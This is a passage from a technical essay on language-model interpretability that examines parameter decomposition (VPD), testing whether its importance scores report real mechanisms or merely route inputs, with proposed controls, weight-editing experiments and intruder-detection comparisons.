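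1. They run the trained importance network on the prompt and list the subcomponents with a score above zero at each word.
2. Each of these gets an adjustable score of its own, which starts at the network's value. All other scores stay at zero.
3. They freeze the model and the subcomponents, and train only the new scores. The loss rewards a high probability for the chosen next word and penalises high scores.
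4. At each step they draw random masks from the range the new scores allow, and also search for damaging ones. The search may adjust only the subcomponents listed in the first step, while the rest get random masks.

The last restriction replaces the sharing of masks across texts in VPD's training, which is impossible with a single prompt.

The damaging masks are still needed when the parts are frozen, as the misleading explanation of "her" after "The princess lost" showed. The same thing happened with "The prince lost", after which the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The full procedure kept 160 subcomponents, while a simplified procedure that used the scores themselves as masks kept six.

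The six subcomponents also fail a direct test for routing, which holds the scores fixed and changes the input. When the researchers ran the "princess" prompt with the subcomponents chosen for "prince", the model still predicted "his", while the target model would have switched to "her".

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest an innocent reason: the model predicts male pronouns by default and needs a separate mechanism to override this. Their intervention on the target model supports this. When they removed one subcomponent that carries the information "female" in the last layer's attention, the model's top prediction after "The princess lost" changed to "his". So the six subcomponents are probably real, but the explanation leaves out the mechanism that would have responded to a different noun.

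The bracket prompt "< u , v" gave a similar result. The simplified procedure kept 14 subcomponents, and the full one kept 158. Removing one of the 14 from the target model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, removing a different one alone lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The small set therefore contains parts that matter a great deal, but it fails completely under damaging masks. When they announced VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that such results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random ablations or delete as much as possible.

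This procedure is not an independent check on the importance network. It starts from the network's own scores and can never bring back a subcomponent that the network wrongly scored as zero. No published study seems to have frozen a finished set of subcomponents and trained a fresh importance network on them. Nothing in the method prevents it, since Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2025 that in theory any function could supply the scores. The experiment could go as follows:

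1. Freeze the target model and the subcomponents of a finished decomposition, and discard the importance network.
2. Train several new importance networks from different starting values, using the same penalty with both random and damaging masks. At least one should get much less information, for example only the activity in earlier layers.
3. On new text, compare the new scores with the old ones at each position. Record how many subcomponents each network keeps active and how large the error is under freshly searched masks.
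4. At a sample of positions, remove subcomponents directly, singly and in random groups, and measure how far the output moves. This gives a reference that does not depend on any importance network.
5. Repeat the experiment with a control set of parts that has the same sum but no relation to the model's mechanisms.

The control set is easy to make. If the write vectors are the columns of a matrix U and the read vectors the columns of V, then for any rotation A

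$$U V^{\top} \;=\; (UA)(VA)^{\top}$$

so a random rotation gives new rank-one parts that add up to exactly the same weights.

If the original scores are reports, new networks with enough information should produce similar scores, and those scores should agree with the results of removing parts directly. The control set should need many more active parts. If the original scores depended on an arrangement between the parts and the original network, the new networks should produce different scores or need more active parts for the same error.

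Agreement alone would not distinguish reporting from routing, because a fresh network trained on a frozen ring with weak masks would again learn to pick the nearest direction, which the ring's parts are already shaped for. The number of active parts under strict masks is a better test. For an input along one of the ring's eight directions, eight of the ring's ten parts (seven directions and one piece of filler) contribute to the output, so all eight would need a score of 1, while the correct decomposition never needs more than two.

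### Agreement inside the model

VPD's reconstruction losses compare only final outputs. The masked model could match the original model's output through a different computation, with later layers correcting errors from earlier ones, so it is worth comparing the two models' hidden activations too.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured the mean squared error between the masked model's hidden activations and the target model's. It was 0.41 under random masks and 0.85 with the scores as masks. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the variance of the activations, because an error of 0.41 is small if the variance is 10 and large if it is 1. For comparison, the researchers trained another decomposition with an extra loss on hidden activations. Its error under random masks was 0.33, so training directly on this error reduced it by only about a fifth.

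One argument against a perfect match is that a decomposition that reproduced harmless interference would have to count unused parts as important. This is reasonable, but it means that a moderate error could reflect either harmless interference or a changed computation. Reporting the error separately for directions that affect the output would help distinguish the two.

Cao and colleagues, who developed the rival method that uses a sparse autoencoder's encoder, tried a related change. They trained VPD on one matrix in each of three language models, with and without a loss on that matrix's own output. The extra loss made the components slightly easier to interpret in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it reduced the precision of weight edits from 0.9 to 0.3 times that of random edits. In the two larger models, it improved precision slightly, to 0.7 and 1.1 times that of random edits. Matching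 one matrix's output more closely was therefore not enough to make its components useful for editing.

Another way to detect compensation is to change what each layer receives. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers of their model with transcoders trained on the model's final output. In one version, each transcoder received the target model's clean activity, and in the other, it received activity that included errors from earlier replacements. They then tested both versions and VPD under each condition, measuring the increase in cross-entropy. For VPD, they kept every subcomponent that scored above zero and ran it at full strength.

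| Replacement | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders had learned to correct one another's errors, so a good final output was weak evidence that any one of them matched its layer. VPD does worse than the best transcoders in their own training condition, but its performance barely changes between conditions. This is good evidence that it does not depend on a particular pattern of errors.

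VPD's increase was also at least 0.32 when the researchers replaced only one feed-forward layer at a time, but with the same kind of mask on all 24 matrices, the model's cross-entropy rose by only 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. This is less reassuring, because masking more of the model should not do less harm unless the masked matrices partly compensate for one another, as in the invented "golf" mechanism that gives the right total only when both layers are masked. VPD trains on random selections of matrices, which should discourage this, and the two figures may come from different texts. Measuring both on the same text would be an easy way to settle the question.

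### Editing the weights

After an edit to the weights, the model runs without masks or the importance network, so a subcomponent acts whenever the activity matches its read direction. If the importance network had been distinguishing between contexts, the edit would also affect the wrong ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but not on ordinary colons. They picked one, with write vector u and read vector v, and changed the weight matrix W to

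$$W' \;=\; W - \Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o\rVert}\Big)v^{\top}$$

where u_o is the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o" and α sets the strength. The edit removes the old write vector and puts in one that completes every emoticon as a surprised face. (The minus sign is correct because this subcomponent's dot product with the activity is negative on emoticons.)

For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to the same matrix, to do the same job with as few side effects as possible. Within 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, adapters trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit, but they had larger ones on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit in both cases. The manual edit needed no training examples beyond those used for the decomposition.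 Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

A follow-up experiment in 2026 used the same model and decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. It trained only the multiplier on one subcomponent in the last layer's value matrix, a subcomponent whose automatic label mentions only German. The aim was to raise the loss on German text to about 10.83, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, while keeping English intact. Training the multiplier on 4 German tokens achieved this and raised the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens.

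The side effects are more informative than the speed. The training objective mistakenly protected only English. The adapters often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well, and so did an earlier version of the edit that rescaled 16 subcomponents, most of them labelled as responding to foreign text in general. The better of the two single-number solutions, which reverses the subcomponent's sign, left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian. A closer look at the subcomponent's examples indicated that it responds to some Italian too. An adapter confined to the same value matrix still harmed all three languages, so the choice of matrix does not explain the single-number edit's precision.

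The experiment's author admits that the comparison is "in a sense" cheating. Making the decomposition and its labels had already used a great deal of German text, which the count of 4 tokens leaves out. The author also calls the work an exploratory case study.

Both experiments are evidence that a subcomponent's read direction can distinguish contexts without the importance network. They are weaker evidence that the target model contains that subcomponent as a separate mechanism, because a ring would pass the same test. Subtracting the ring's first subcomponent from the identity matrix gives W = I − d₀d₀ᵀ, which maps an input along d₀ to zero and leaves perpendicular inputs unchanged. The edit looks perfectly targeted, even though d₀ is only one of eight arbitrary directions. Christensen and Smith's more careful edit, which removes only as much of a direction pair as the original matrix contains,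 gives the same result because the identity matrix maps d₀ to itself at full strength.

A useful control would be to repeat the edit with a direction from an ordinary linear probe trained to detect German in the same activity. If rescaling the matrix along that direction worked equally well, the success of the original edit would be little evidence for the decomposition.

Hand-picked edits also don't show how typical the chosen subcomponents are. Cao and colleagues tested edits systematically, using 50 features of a separately trained sparse autoencoder. For each feature, they deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on it and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. VPD's edits were 0.9 times as well targeted as random ones in GPT-2 small and 0.5 times as well targeted in Gemma-2-2B. They were also no better targeted than random ones in Qwen-3-8B. Poor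 tuning may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown that VPD's typical subcomponents can be edited precisely in a model of that size.

### Untrained models

The supermask results make it important to know how a method behaves on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes, some trained and some with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, the random and trained models produced similar reconstruction quality and similar scores for how well an automatic procedure could explain the features. They conclude that high average scores do not guarantee that the features are learned or play a part in the computation, and they recommend routine comparison with random baselines.

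No one seems to have published such a control for parameter decomposition. It would need care because an untrained language model usually gives every token nearly the same probability, so deleting most of its weights hardly changes the output. The importance network could then score almost everything as zero with almost no error, which would make the comparison meaningless.

A better control would still produce output worth reconstructing. Researchers could randomise some layers and retrain the others, or train the model on text with its words shuffled. They would then compare its number of active subcomponents, error under damaging masks and precision of edits with the normal model's. If the randomised layers yielded equally specific subcomponents for grammar or brackets, those subcomponents would be artefacts of the decomposition.

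### Intruder detection

Cao and colleagues compared their components with VPD's using an odd-one-out test called *intruder detection*. They ran ten trials for each of 200 components per method.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found that VPD's subcomponents did about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's output, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. This was true only when they ignored scores below 0.1. Including those scores made the results much worse. When Cao and colleagues applied the same threshold to VPD on their two larger models, the results stayed close to chance.

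In these tests, a VPD subcomponent counts as active when the importance network scores it high enough, so the intruder test depends only on the scores and the texts. Replacing every read and write vector with random numbers while keeping the scores would not change the result, even though the decomposition would no longer compute anything useful. A routing network, which sorts inputs into coherent groups, can therefore easily score well.

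A low result does not prove routing either. Two of VPD's subcomponents in the second layer, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, direct attention to recent words. They are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed different query subcomponents, only removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words, so it is one of the better-supported mechanisms in the decomposition. But examples of a subcomponent that is active almost everywhere are practically random text, so a judge would have little chance of finding the intruder among them.
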